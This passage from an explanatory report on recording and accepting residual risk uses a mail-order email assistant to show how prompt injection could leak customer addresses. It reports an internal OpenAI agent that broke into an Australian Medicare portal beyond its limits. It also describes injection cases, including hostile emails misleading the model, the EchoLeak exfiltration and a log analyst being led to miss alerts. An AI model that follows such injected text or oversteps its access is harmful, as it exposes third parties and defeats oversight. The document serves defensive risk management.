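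| Remaining harm | One leak: a stranger learns where somebody lives, which could lead to violence. Worst plausible case: all 80,000 addresses in a weekend, at a cost of about $900,000. The insurer has not confirmed cover. | Medium |
| Owner | Helen Brandt, head of customer service | Security team |
| Conditions | Both controls stay on. A clerk checks refused lookups every working day and can switch the assistant off. | (blank) |
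| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | Annual review |
| Reopen if | The model, instructions, tools or data sources change; an address leaks; or staff trace three refused lookups in 12 months to hostile emails | A breach occurs |
| Status | Awaiting the owner's decision | Closed |

The bad entry's main fault appears when the system changes. Suppose that in March a developer lets the assistant look up any order by its number, so that people can ask about presents someone else ordered. This removes a control that the usable entry relies on and breaks one of its conditions, which triggers a reassessment. The bad entry would still look true, and nobody reading it would learn that the risk had grown.

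The entry also lists an address check that is only planned, so it doesn't protect anyone yet. Nobody can compare a rating of "Low" with a tolerance of one leak a year. The security team doesn't run the mailbox, and the entry names nobody who would have to answer a customer's complaint. Reviewing the risk only after a breach means a customer has to be harmed first. "Closed" is the most misleading word in the entry, because the risk will last as long as the assistant does.

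A risk owner would probably sign the bad entry more readily, because the usable one states the uncomfortable possibility that a year with many attacks could produce ten times the tolerated number of leaks.

The six refused requests are worth recording, even though nothing leaked, because they show that hostile emails still misled the model about 2% of the time and that the lookup limit kept the addresses private. The test exercised that limit only six times, so the developers should test it directly with many kinds of request. The alarm in the "Reopen if" row is based on the same 2% figure. At that rate, three refusals suggest about 150 hostile emails, more than the hundred a year that the company planned for. The alarm is rough because the numbers are so small, and honest customers asking about presents will also trigger refusals, so somebody has to trace each one.

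Some risks also need a joint entry. In NIST's example, a website failure and a help-desk failure may need a third entry on what happens if both fail at once. The mailbox needs a joint entry for an administrator accidentally turning off sender authentication, because the lookup limit also depends on that authentication.

### Plans of action and milestones

US federal agencies also keep a plan of action and milestones, a list of weaknesses that someone has agreed to fix. Each item describes the weakness and gives the person responsible, the resources required, the steps and their completion dates. Agencies remove an item from the plan once the weakness is fixed, but they keep an accepted risk in the risk register for as long as the system runs.

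For the mailbox, "add the address check by 15 January" belongs in such a plan, but "stop strangers from misleading the model" does not, because nobody can give an honest completion date for the second. If the company lists it anyway, someone will have to postpone the date every quarter. The item will look like work in progress, and nobody will ever have to decide whether to live with the risk. A company can also make the opposite mistake and accept a weakness that a developer could fix in a week.

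The same risk can appear in both the register and the plan. The register entry describes the risk with today's controls, and the plan lists the work that should reduce it. When the developers have finished and tested the address check, the company removes that item from the plan and reassesses the register entry.

### One standing weakness or many vulnerabilities

If a team files each new wording that misleads the assistant as a separate ticket in the vulnerability tracker, the risk owner may accept forty tickets without ever considering the risk of prompt injection as a whole. The tracker works well for ordinary bugs, which developers can pick up and fix. With prompt injection, they may block one wording and close the ticket, only for another wording to work a month later. If they can't block a wording, the risk owner has to accept that ticket, and then the next one.

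Separate tickets also hide the design decision behind them all, which was to let a model with access to orders read strangers' email.

One alternative is to file the consequence instead of the injection. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do once an attacker has misled it. His example is an application that lets people chat with an AI about their email. An attacker could extract a summary of someone's mail through an image that loads from the attacker's server, an email that the assistant sends, or a web request. Each route has a different fix, such as blocking images from unknown sites or asking the user to approve outgoing mail. Thacker, who reports bugs for rewards, complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection.

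In the other 5% of cases, Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability. He describes an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs might cause it to ignore a real attack, and limiting its tools would not help, because the harm comes from the missing alert. A person could review everything, but then the AI analyst would have no purpose. Thacker advises reducing the risk as far as prompts, filters and training allow, and accepting the rest. The mailbox's false refund hotline was similar, because the harm came from what the assistant wrote.

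Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, argues that a vulnerability doesn't stop being one because an organisation has to accept it. He gives the example of the Pope, whose closeness to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even though his role requires it. Miessler worries that people who call such a thing background risk will stop looking for ways round it. He also points out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, although it, like prompt injection, comes from confusing instructions with data.

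The comparison with SQL injection suggests a way to settle much of this. Security engineers record SQL injection at two levels. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw, has a single entry for it, CWE-89. An instance in a particular product can get its own number in a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Prompt injection already gets CVE numbers when it has a specific consequence. Hive Security describes one such case, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which a hostile email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to send a user's files to an attacker. Miessler himself agrees that a report to a bug-bounty programme should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

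The mail-order company can do the same. It keeps one standing entry in the risk register, which says that any text the assistant reads may mislead it, and attaches design rules that apply to every future change:

- The assistant gets no access that the sender of the email doesn't already have.
- Ordinary code, and never the model, decides who receives a reply.
- Nobody adds a new source of text to the passage without updating the threat model.

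A new wording that misleads the model but gets nothing past the controls counts as further evidence for the standing entry. A missing or broken control gets its own ticket, with an assigned developer and a deadline. People could still come to ignore the standing entry, as Miessler fears, so it needs an expiry date. At each renewal, the owner should check whether a safer design has become available.

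### What suppliers must pass on

The mail-order company needs information from its supplier to write a good entry, and its customers need information from the company to protect themselves. Two documents cover this sharing of information, and one is much stricter than the other.

The weaker one is NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under outcome 1.4, usually cited as Manage 1.4, an organisation documents the negative residual risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users. Telling them about those risks is only a suggested action, as is passing on known limitations and requirements for safe operation. Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Someone reading that literally could leave out the address leak, because the lookup limit mitigates it. The suggested actions are more helpful because they include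 risks that have had only minimal mitigation. NIST is now revising the framework, so this wording may change.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), a European standard published in December 2025, is the stricter document. A developer that identifies a security threat it can't resolve must tell the system's operators, so that they can include it in their own threat models. The operators must then tell end users. According to the standard, this is necessary because "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations apply controls.

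In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The supplier is required to pass on the threat, but describing it in detail, with its potential impacts and recommended actions, is only recommended. A supplier could therefore arguably comply with one sentence saying that its model may follow instructions hidden in documents. The mail-order company should ask for more, including the attack success rate, the test conditions and the controls that the supplier expects its customers to add. It shouldn't copy the supplier's rating into its own register, because that rating doesn't cover the order lookup.

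ETSI also requires an operator that uses a supplier's poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls, and share the documentation with end users. One acceptable justification is that no other supplier exists.

These duties leave a gap in the mailbox case. ETSI's end users are the people who use the system, such as a customer who emails a question. Someone who has only received a present from the company isn't an end user, but the assistant's lookup could still expose their address. The standard recommends helping such people during and after an incident, but doesn't require anyone to warn them beforehand. The company could close the gap by mentioning the assistant in its privacy notice and in the parcels it delivers.

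### What model documentation leaves out

Much of this information could come with the model, but the usual formats have no place for it. Developers often document a model in a model card, a short standard description that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Appel points out that none of its nine sections is about security. The closest is the section on ethical considerations, which covers risks, harms and mitigations in general. Datasheets for Datasets, the best-known format for documenting training data, also has no questions specifically about security.

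Developers often leave even the existing sections of model cards empty. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks, limitations and biases. That study is a few years old, and the largest developers now publish long system cards with results for prompt injection, but a company that downloads a small model from a public site may still find almost no documentation.

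Appel proposes a tenth section for model cards, covering how attractive the model is to attackers, where its training data came from, which protections the developer applied, how many queries a user can make, and the results of security tests. The questions added for datasets would include one about known successful attacks. Nobody has tested whether the new section makes systems safer, and Appel warns that the people filling it in may not know the answers. ETSI also requires developers to pass on threats they tried and failed to resolve. The proposal has no item for these, but a buyer can ask for them separately.

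### Publishing the threat model

Telling users about a risk is awkward when anyone can be a user. The mail-order company's warning to its customers will also reach people who want to attack the mailbox. Many companies don't publish their threat models for the same reason.

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that companies should publish their threat models. Without one, a buyer has to trust that the seller thought of everything, or spend a lot of money repeating the analysis. Even the source code isn't enough, because it leaves out some decisions and operating procedures. With a threat model, the buyer can see which threats the seller has dealt with and which ones are left to the buyer. Kohnfelder and Shostack list several organisations that have published a threat model or something close to one, including Meta, for the system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI. They advise companies to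 remove names, internal links and trade secrets, but to keep the threats they have fully dealt with, since readers would otherwise wonder whether anyone had considered them.

Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection to publishing a threat model, which is that it gives attackers a road map. They argue that a threat model describes how a company has secured its product, and that if publishing it would help attackers, the product probably has a real flaw that the company should fix. They add that determined attackers work out for themselves how to attack a system. The Stuxnet malware got into Iran's Natanz nuclear site even though Iran presumably kept the site's details secret.

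They argue from experience and examples, and leave testing the claims to future research. They also read the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as practically requiring publication from late 2027. The provision they quote requires a product's technical documentation to include a risk assessment, which doesn't by itself mean that the public may read it.

The reply to the objection is weaker for systems that contain a language model, because prompt injection can't be fixed. But attackers already know that language models can be misled, so the company tells them little by admitting it. Publishing the wordings that worked in tests or the alarm threshold would help them much more. For example, an attacker who knew that three refused lookups trigger a review could stop after two.

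In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) want developers to publish much of their risk documentation, but allow them to leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see those details. The mail-order company could follow this approach by publishing the scenario, the two controls and some advice for customers, such as checking the recall page before relying on an emailed answer about safety. Its auditor and insurer would get the full entry, including the test emails.

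## Who may accept the risk, and how the decision is made

In its record of the address leak, the mail-order company lists Helen Brandt, the head of customer service, as the risk owner. She has not yet decided whether to accept the risk. She is the obvious person to ask, because she runs the mailbox and her department would gain the staff time that the assistant saves. But the risk falls mostly on people outside the company, so it is doubtful whether someone who benefits from the assistant should approve it. The company needs a rule about who may sign and what that person has to read first.

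### The federal procedure

US federal agencies have the best-documented procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually cited as SP 800-37 Revision 2, includes an Authorize step, which agencies must complete before a system goes live. Suppose a federal agency that sells park passes by post wants to use the same email assistant. Once assessors have tested the controls, the agency works through five tasks:

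1. Task R-1 is the package. The system owner, who manages the assistant, puts together the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, the plan of action and milestones, and a summary. The mailbox handles personal information, so the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before anyone accepts the risk.
2. Task R-2 is the risk determination. The authorising official, or a representative, works out how large the risk is, together with the agency's heads of security and privacy. An official who oversees risk across the agency can add facts that the package may lack, such as the agency's risk tolerance and which systems depend on each other.
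3. Task R-3 is the response. The authorising official decides which weaknesses the system owner must fix before launch. The fixes go into the plan of action, and assessors retest the repaired controls. Any weakness the official accepts stays in the assessors' report, and the agency watches for changes in the risk.
4. Task R-4 is the decision. The authorising official consults the agency-wide risk official, then approves or refuses the system. The system owner has to acknowledge any terms and conditions and carry them out.
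5. Task R-5 is the report. The authorising official tells other senior officials about the decision and any serious weaknesses, so that they can consider it alongside the agency's other risks.

R-3 requires assessors who retest a control to add the new findings to their report and leave the original results unchanged. If the assistant leaked three addresses in its first test and none in its last, the authorising official sees both results and can ask how many tests came in between.

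### What the official signs

The authorising official signs to confirm that the risk of running the system is acceptable, not that the system is secure. The official has to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency, so a leak of someone's address counts even if it doesn't harm the agency.

The official can't delegate this decision. NIST (2021) allows a representative to do all of the official's other work, but not to approve the package or accept the risk. The purpose of the step is accountability. If officials could delegate the signature, the people who most need the system to launch would probably end up signing, and a senior official could later claim to have known nothing about the decision. NIST also doesn't let the system owner act as authorising official, because the two roles have conflicting interests. Brandt is the closest the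 mail-order company has to a system owner, so under the federal rule she could not approve her own assistant.

The official may still not understand the package. Someone with dozens of systems to approve may read only the summary, which gives its writer a lot of influence. A simple check is to ask the official, before they sign, to explain how an address could leak and which two controls are supposed to prevent it.

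The official can approve the assistant with conditions, and for a system like this one they matter a great deal. If the agency's tests, like the company's, used only English emails without attachments, the official could authorise the assistant to answer only such emails until 1 June, provided that both controls stay on and a clerk checks refused lookups every working day. Everything else would go to staff. The official then has to keep checking that the system owner follows the conditions, since a condition that nobody checks has no effect. (An agency with good enough monitoring can replace the end date with regular reviews, which NIST calls ongoing authorisation.)

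Two other kinds of approval save agencies from repeating work. An authorisation to use lets an agency adopt a system that another federal body has already authorised, after the agency's own official has reviewed that body's authorisation package. A common control authorisation covers a safeguard that several systems share, such as the mail server's check on senders.

If the risk is too high, the official denies authorisation. A new system can't start, and one that is already running has to stop completely. The official or a representative then works with the system owner on a plan to correct the weaknesses. NIST permits a short-term authorisation with an end date, so that an agency can test a system in its real setting while still installing the controls. It doesn't permit an "interim" authorisation, which would let a system run until a proper decision is made.

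### A second signature for high-impact AI

For some uses of AI, federal agencies need a separate signature accepting the risk, in addition to the authorisation to operate. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for agencies, introduced the current requirement in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments before signing.

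OMB wants agencies to give this second decision to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the work's outcome. That is nearly the opposite of NIST's approach. The argument for OMB's approach is that a distant official sees the risk but gets no credit for the benefit, and so may refuse everything. Brandt knows what happens when customers wait three days for a reply, but she also has the strongest incentive to think the risk is small. Requiring both signatures gives an agency some protection against both needless refusals and underestimated risks.

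The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive required practices for a particular application. The officer must first assess the risk of that system in its setting and conclude in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. The agency also publishes a summary of the waiver and its justification. A waiver excuses the agency from a practice such as independent review, but granting one doesn't mean accepting the system's risk or authorising the system to run.

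These waivers still appear to be available. Agencies were applying the memorandum in late August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Some agencies have set a stricter test. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

Agencies rarely use waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the compliance deadline in April 2026 for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived independent review of the tool, even though it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which should have made the waiver unnecessary.

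The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies follow the rules, because an agency that decides a use is not high-impact doesn't have to follow any of the practices. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact in April. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact. It reasoned that the output is not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets the job.

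Much of this dispute depends on whether officials actually review the output independently. An agency could measure this by planting bad recommendations, as the mail-order company could with its clerks.

### How a private company can do it

NIST offers its procedure to private organisations on a voluntary basis, and many companies use something shorter. A common approach is to tie the level of sign-off to the severity of the risk. The mail-order company might adopt limits like these, which are invented:

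| Worst plausible harm | Who may accept it | Longest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20,000 a year, and nobody injured | Head of the department | 12 months |
| Up to $250,000 a year, and nobody injured | Finance director | 9 months |
| Any larger loss, or a possible injury | Chief executive, who informs the board | 6 months |

Brandt could accept the risk of unauthorised refunds herself, as long as the worst plausible loss stays below $20,000 a year. She would have to refer the risk of an address leak to the chief executive, because a leak could cost $900,000 and lead to violence. She would also have to refer the risk from the recalled heater, despite its small expected loss, because a fire could injure someone.

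Managers can get round such limits by splitting a large risk into small ones. They might record the address leak as one entry for instructions in emails and another for instructions in gift messages, each with a modest estimate. The company should add up the estimates for entries that share a cause before deciding who signs.

If the returns and marketing departments each accept a small risk from the same supplier's model, one flaw could affect both on the same day. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide (Witte, 2026), deals with this by feeding technology risk registers into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise, which senior leaders oversee.

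The company should also have different people build, test and approve the assistant. Developers can explain the system to the testers, but they shouldn't choose the emails for the final test or edit its results. A company with only one development team can hire an outside tester or borrow a developer from another project. Independence also depends on reporting lines and pay, so a tester who shares the developers' launch bonus isn't independent. Brandt's role is to make the case for the assistant, including the harm that slow replies do to customers, and to answer the chief executive's questions about it.

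Companies also grant exceptions, which let a system run without a control that company policy requires. Suppose the policy requires the address check, which the developers expect to finish by 15 January. The chief executive could let the assistant run without it until 31 January.

What happens on 1 February matters more than the date. If the exception's expiry only triggers a reminder, somebody will probably extend it, and after a few extensions it will be permanent. The company can instead use ordinary code to block the assistant from sending addresses from that day unless the check is working. It can also require a more senior signature for every extension, or the board's agreement if the chief executive signed the first one. OMB's waivers are weaker here because they have no fixed end date and continue as long as the Chief AI Officer certifies them each year.

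### When a supplier holds the model

Both procedures assume that the person signing can get evidence about the system. With a rented model, the supplier has the weights and the training data, and it produced many of the test results. NIST tells an organisation to make sure outside providers supply the information it needs for the decision. A large agency can write this requirement into a contract. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that federal buyers were also due to get AI-specific purchasing terms on 19 October 2026. A mail-order company has much less bargaining power and will usually get the same system card as every other customer.

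OMB suggests two ways to test a model that an agency can't inspect. The agency can send questions to the service and observe its answers, or it can give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The first is better for the mailbox, because the company sees every reply itself. Either way, the supplier receives the test emails, and a model that has trained on them will do better on the test than on real attacks. OMB warns agencies about suppliers that train on test data, and the company's contract should forbid this.

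The record should separate what the company has tested from what the supplier has only reported, so that the signer can ask what would happen if the supplier's figures were wrong. Wrong figures would matter less for the address leak, because the company's own code limits lookups. For the heater, the company relies more on the model, because its own code may not recognise every recalled product. If the company can't check the supplier's evidence, it can choose a design that depends less on it.

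Staff can also change the system after the acceptance is signed. An employee might connect the assistant to the courier's delivery records to answer questions about late parcels. This may take a few clicks, and it gives a misled model a second source of addresses that the lookup limit doesn't protect. NIST tells organisations to watch for unauthorised changes, find their cause, and retrain staff if training is the problem. Its examples are mostly of hardware, configurations and patches, which IT staff usually handle, but anyone in customer service might connect a tool. The company should therefore let only an administrator connect tools, and should make the approved list of tools a condition of the acceptance.

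Some employees will paste customers' emails into an AI service that nobody has approved, so there is no package and nobody has signed for the risk. A faster approval process might help more than a ban, because people often turn to unapproved services when approval takes months.

### US guidance for AI systems is still unfinished

Agencies choose many of their controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. It covers information systems in general. NIST is therefore writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

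- adapting and using generative models, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive models
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for the developers of AI systems

The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By that date NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models, but no complete overlay, so someone approving an email assistant has none to check it against.

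A second project, which began as the Cyber AI Profile, is further along. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. NIST has published a preliminary draft and held working sessions on it in spring 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists it as "Reviewing Comments". Officials can draw questions from both projects. They have a detailed procedure for signing, but there is not yet a final federal list of controls for the kind of system they are signing for.

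### When the signer does not bear the harm

A leaked address may force a customer to move house but cause only brief trouble for the chief executive who accepted the risk. Suppose one such leak happens each year and costs the company $2,000 in staff time and the customer $30,000. A control that prevents the leak for $10,000 a year is worthwhile if everyone's losses count, but a chief executive who considers only the company's losses would reject it.

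An agent can also harm organisations that have no connection with its operator. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

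The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The government then added to the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

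Services Australia had no say in whether OpenAI ran the agent. For almost three months it also didn't know about a weakness in its own portal that somebody else could have exploited. Under NIST's joint authorisation procedure, officials from several organisations accept a risk together. This works for organisations that know in advance that they share a system, as the mail-order company and its courier might, but OpenAI could not realistically have asked every organisation whose website its agent might visit.

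Laws only partly solve this problem. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and notification duties give victims a chance to protect themselves. If the customer in the example could always recover the $30,000, the company would buy the $10,000 control. But the customer has to learn of the leak, trace it to the company and afford a claim. If only one customer in five manages that, the company expects to pay $6,000 in compensation on top of its own $2,000, which is still less than the control costs. Money is also a poor remedy for a person whose violent former partner has found them.

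Notification also has limits, because it comes after the harm and only if the operator notices what happened, which took OpenAI up to 54 days. A duty that covers only leaks of personal data would not apply to a breach that exposed none. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that recommends coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government when an agent exceeds its limits. Parnes (2026) writes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

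Even without a law requiring it, the mail-order company can count all of its customers' losses when it estimates the harm, including losses that nobody could make it pay. It can also copy the federal privacy review by having its privacy officer read each risk acceptance record on behalf of the people whose addresses are in the database, and object in writing if the risk to them is too high. If the chief executive signs anyway, the objection and the reasons for overruling it should go to the board.

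## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

The mail-order company's chief executive has the authority to accept the risk of an address leak and must now decide whether to accept it. If 100 hostile emails arrive in a year, the company expects them to leak at most one address. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the chief executive compares it with. Five tests are in common use, and they can give different answers for the same figures.

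### Five tests applied to the address leak

Suppose the assistant really does leak one address a year. As in the earlier example, a leak costs the company $2,000 and the customer $30,000. The assistant saves $90,000 a year in staff time. For $60,000 a year, the company could also have a clerk check every reply that contains an address, which would stop three leaks in four. (All of these figures are invented.)

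| Test | What it asks | Answer for the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance | Is the risk within a limit set in advance? | Yes, just: one leak a year against a limit of one |
| Cost against benefit | Do the gains exceed the losses? | Run the assistant without the clerk |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would reducing the risk further cost grossly more than it is worth? | Run the assistant with the clerk |
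| Comparison | Is the risk lower than one that people already run? | Depends on the comparison |
| Prohibition | Does this involve something that no benefit can justify? | Run the assistant, but keep some customers' addresses out of its reach |

A fixed tolerance is the easiest of these to check and hard to reinterpret after the results come in. But it gives a company already under the limit no reason to improve. If a $500 change would halve the number of leaks, the company could turn it down and still pass. The company also needs a separate reason for setting the limit at one leak a year instead of five or none.

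Weighing cost against benefit takes two calculations. The assistant saves $90,000 and causes losses of $32,000, so it is worth running. The clerk would prevent 0.75 × $32,000 = $24,000 of those losses at a cost of $60,000, so the clerk is not worth hiring. However, this method adds up everyone's dollars as if they belonged to one person, but the company receives the $90,000 and a customer who never agreed to the arrangement loses $30,000.

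ALARP, a principle from UK safety regulation, favours safety by requiring the company to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The clerk costs 2.5 times as much as the losses prevented, so the company has to hire the clerk if it sets the threshold for "grossly more" at three times. A second clerk, who rechecks the same replies and catches three quarters of the leaks that the first one misses, would cost another $60,000 and prevent only $6,000 of losses. The company doesn't have to hire the second clerk, because the cost is ten times the losses prevented.

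ALARP doesn't specify the ratio, and a company that chose two instead of three would hire nobody. It also sets no upper limit on risk. A severe risk can be as low as reasonably practicable if every way of reducing it is far too expensive, so the company still needs to set a maximum risk above which it won't run the assistant.

The result of a comparison depends heavily on the baseline the company picks. If staff who answer emails by hand give out two addresses a year to people posing as customers, an assistant that leaks fewer makes customers safer. Comparing it with a rival's assistant that leaks five a year doesn't show whether customers are safer. The company could also compare a leak with what is already public. Anyone can buy most people's addresses from a people-search site, so a leak may add little risk for most customers. But the new address of somebody who moved last month to escape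 a violent partner probably isn't listed yet, and that person has the most to lose.

A prohibition only works if it covers something the company controls. The company can't usefully forbid leaks, because nobody can guarantee there will be none, but it can forbid a design. For example, if customers have said that someone is looking for them, it could ban storing their addresses in any database the assistant can reach. Those customers would then have to wait for a member of staff, who may also make mistakes. Some bans are temporary. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until the organisation can manage those risks.

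The tests conflict less if the company uses them in order. It can apply its prohibitions, check the fixed tolerance, and then add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. It should then check that the assistant is still worth running. With one clerk it is, because the yearly gain is $90,000 − $60,000 − $8,000 = $22,000. Comparisons can help the company choose a sensible tolerance, but they are a poor substitute for having one.

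### ALARP for a model that inspects welds

Di Francesco and colleagues applied ALARP to their weld classifier, which they had tested on 246 X-rays. They first calculated the average cost of each way of inspecting a weld, including repairs and the consequences of missed defects. In the hybrid method, as before, the inspector sees only welds flagged for the two worst defects.

| True state of the weld | Human inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
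|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The human inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect and the hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, so the best choice for a whole project depends on the share of welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall once about 84.5% of welds are sound.

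The £4,502 reflects a miss rate above zero, even though the classifier caught all 60 welds with a lack of penetration. Di Francesco and colleagues used a statistical method that starts as if the classifier had already given each of its four possible answers once. After 60 correct results, this puts the chance of passing a weld with this defect as sound at 1 in 64. A miss costs £97,500 on average, so that chance adds about £1,520 per weld.

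They then asked how much the owner should spend on further testing of the classifier:

1. Find the cheapest way to inspect the welds, given what the tests have shown so far.
2. Imagine that further testing reveals the classifier's true error rates. Find the cheapest method for each possible result, and average those costs over all the results.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first. The difference is the most that further testing could be worth.

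Further testing is worth £5,107 for 100 welds with a lack of penetration. It might show that the classifier misses this defect less than about once in 280 welds, and the £350 human inspection would then cost more than it saves. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing because no plausible result would change the choice of method. Testing is therefore most valuable where it could change a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

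This calculation is less demanding than ALARP. It follows the ordinary cost-benefit rule, so the owner can stop testing when it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the owner can stop only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which with a ratio of three might mean spending up to about £15,300. The calculated limit also covers spending on tests but not on safeguards, so an owner could reach it while ignoring a cheap way to make the welds safer. The result depends on the assumed cost of a failure, which would be far too low for a pipe that could burst beside an occupied building.

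The same reasoning can help the mail-order company. If a larger test showed that the true leak rate was 0.1% instead of 1%, the clerk would cost $60,000 a year and prevent only $2,400 of losses, so the company could do without the clerk. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes 2,995 hostile emails without a leak. That is a lot of work, but it could save the company $60,000 a year.

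### What the law and codes require

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act legally requires the remaining risk to be acceptable in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A customer-service mailbox would normally fall outside this group. *Acceptable Misalignment* explains that the provider has to judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If a recruitment system has 20 faults that each wrongly reject five applicants a year, a provider that assessed them one at a time might accept them all without noticing that together they wrongly reject 100 people a year.

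The Act doesn't fully settle how a provider should decide which risks are acceptable. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which sounds stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. In its voluntary framework, NIST deliberately leaves risk tolerance to organisations, communities and regulators.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

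Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and can show compliance by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code covers systemic risks, which are risks of very large-scale harm. A developer that signs must define measurable tiers for these risks and add a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

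OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 partly to comply with the code, sets out such criteria, including three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, while one in the highest can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless added safeguards reduce that risk enough. When it accepts a risk, it records the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

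These tiers describe what a model can do, which is closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. A model in the top tier with excellent safeguards might be safer than one in the middle tier with poor safeguards. OpenAI also considers the probability of harm and the quality of the safeguards. It counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, from a single incident as severe harm, but its description of this step doesn't include a maximum acceptable probability of such harm.

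Banks have managed model risk formally since the 2008 financial crisis. UK rules, for example, require banks to list all their models, have them independently validated and make the board accountable for them, as Di Francesco and colleagues describe. But SR 26-2, the April 2026 US guidance on banks' model risk, does not cover generative or agentic models. A US bank that wanted an email assistant like the mail-order company's would have to look elsewhere for a standard for accepting the remaining risk.

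### How twelve developers set their limits

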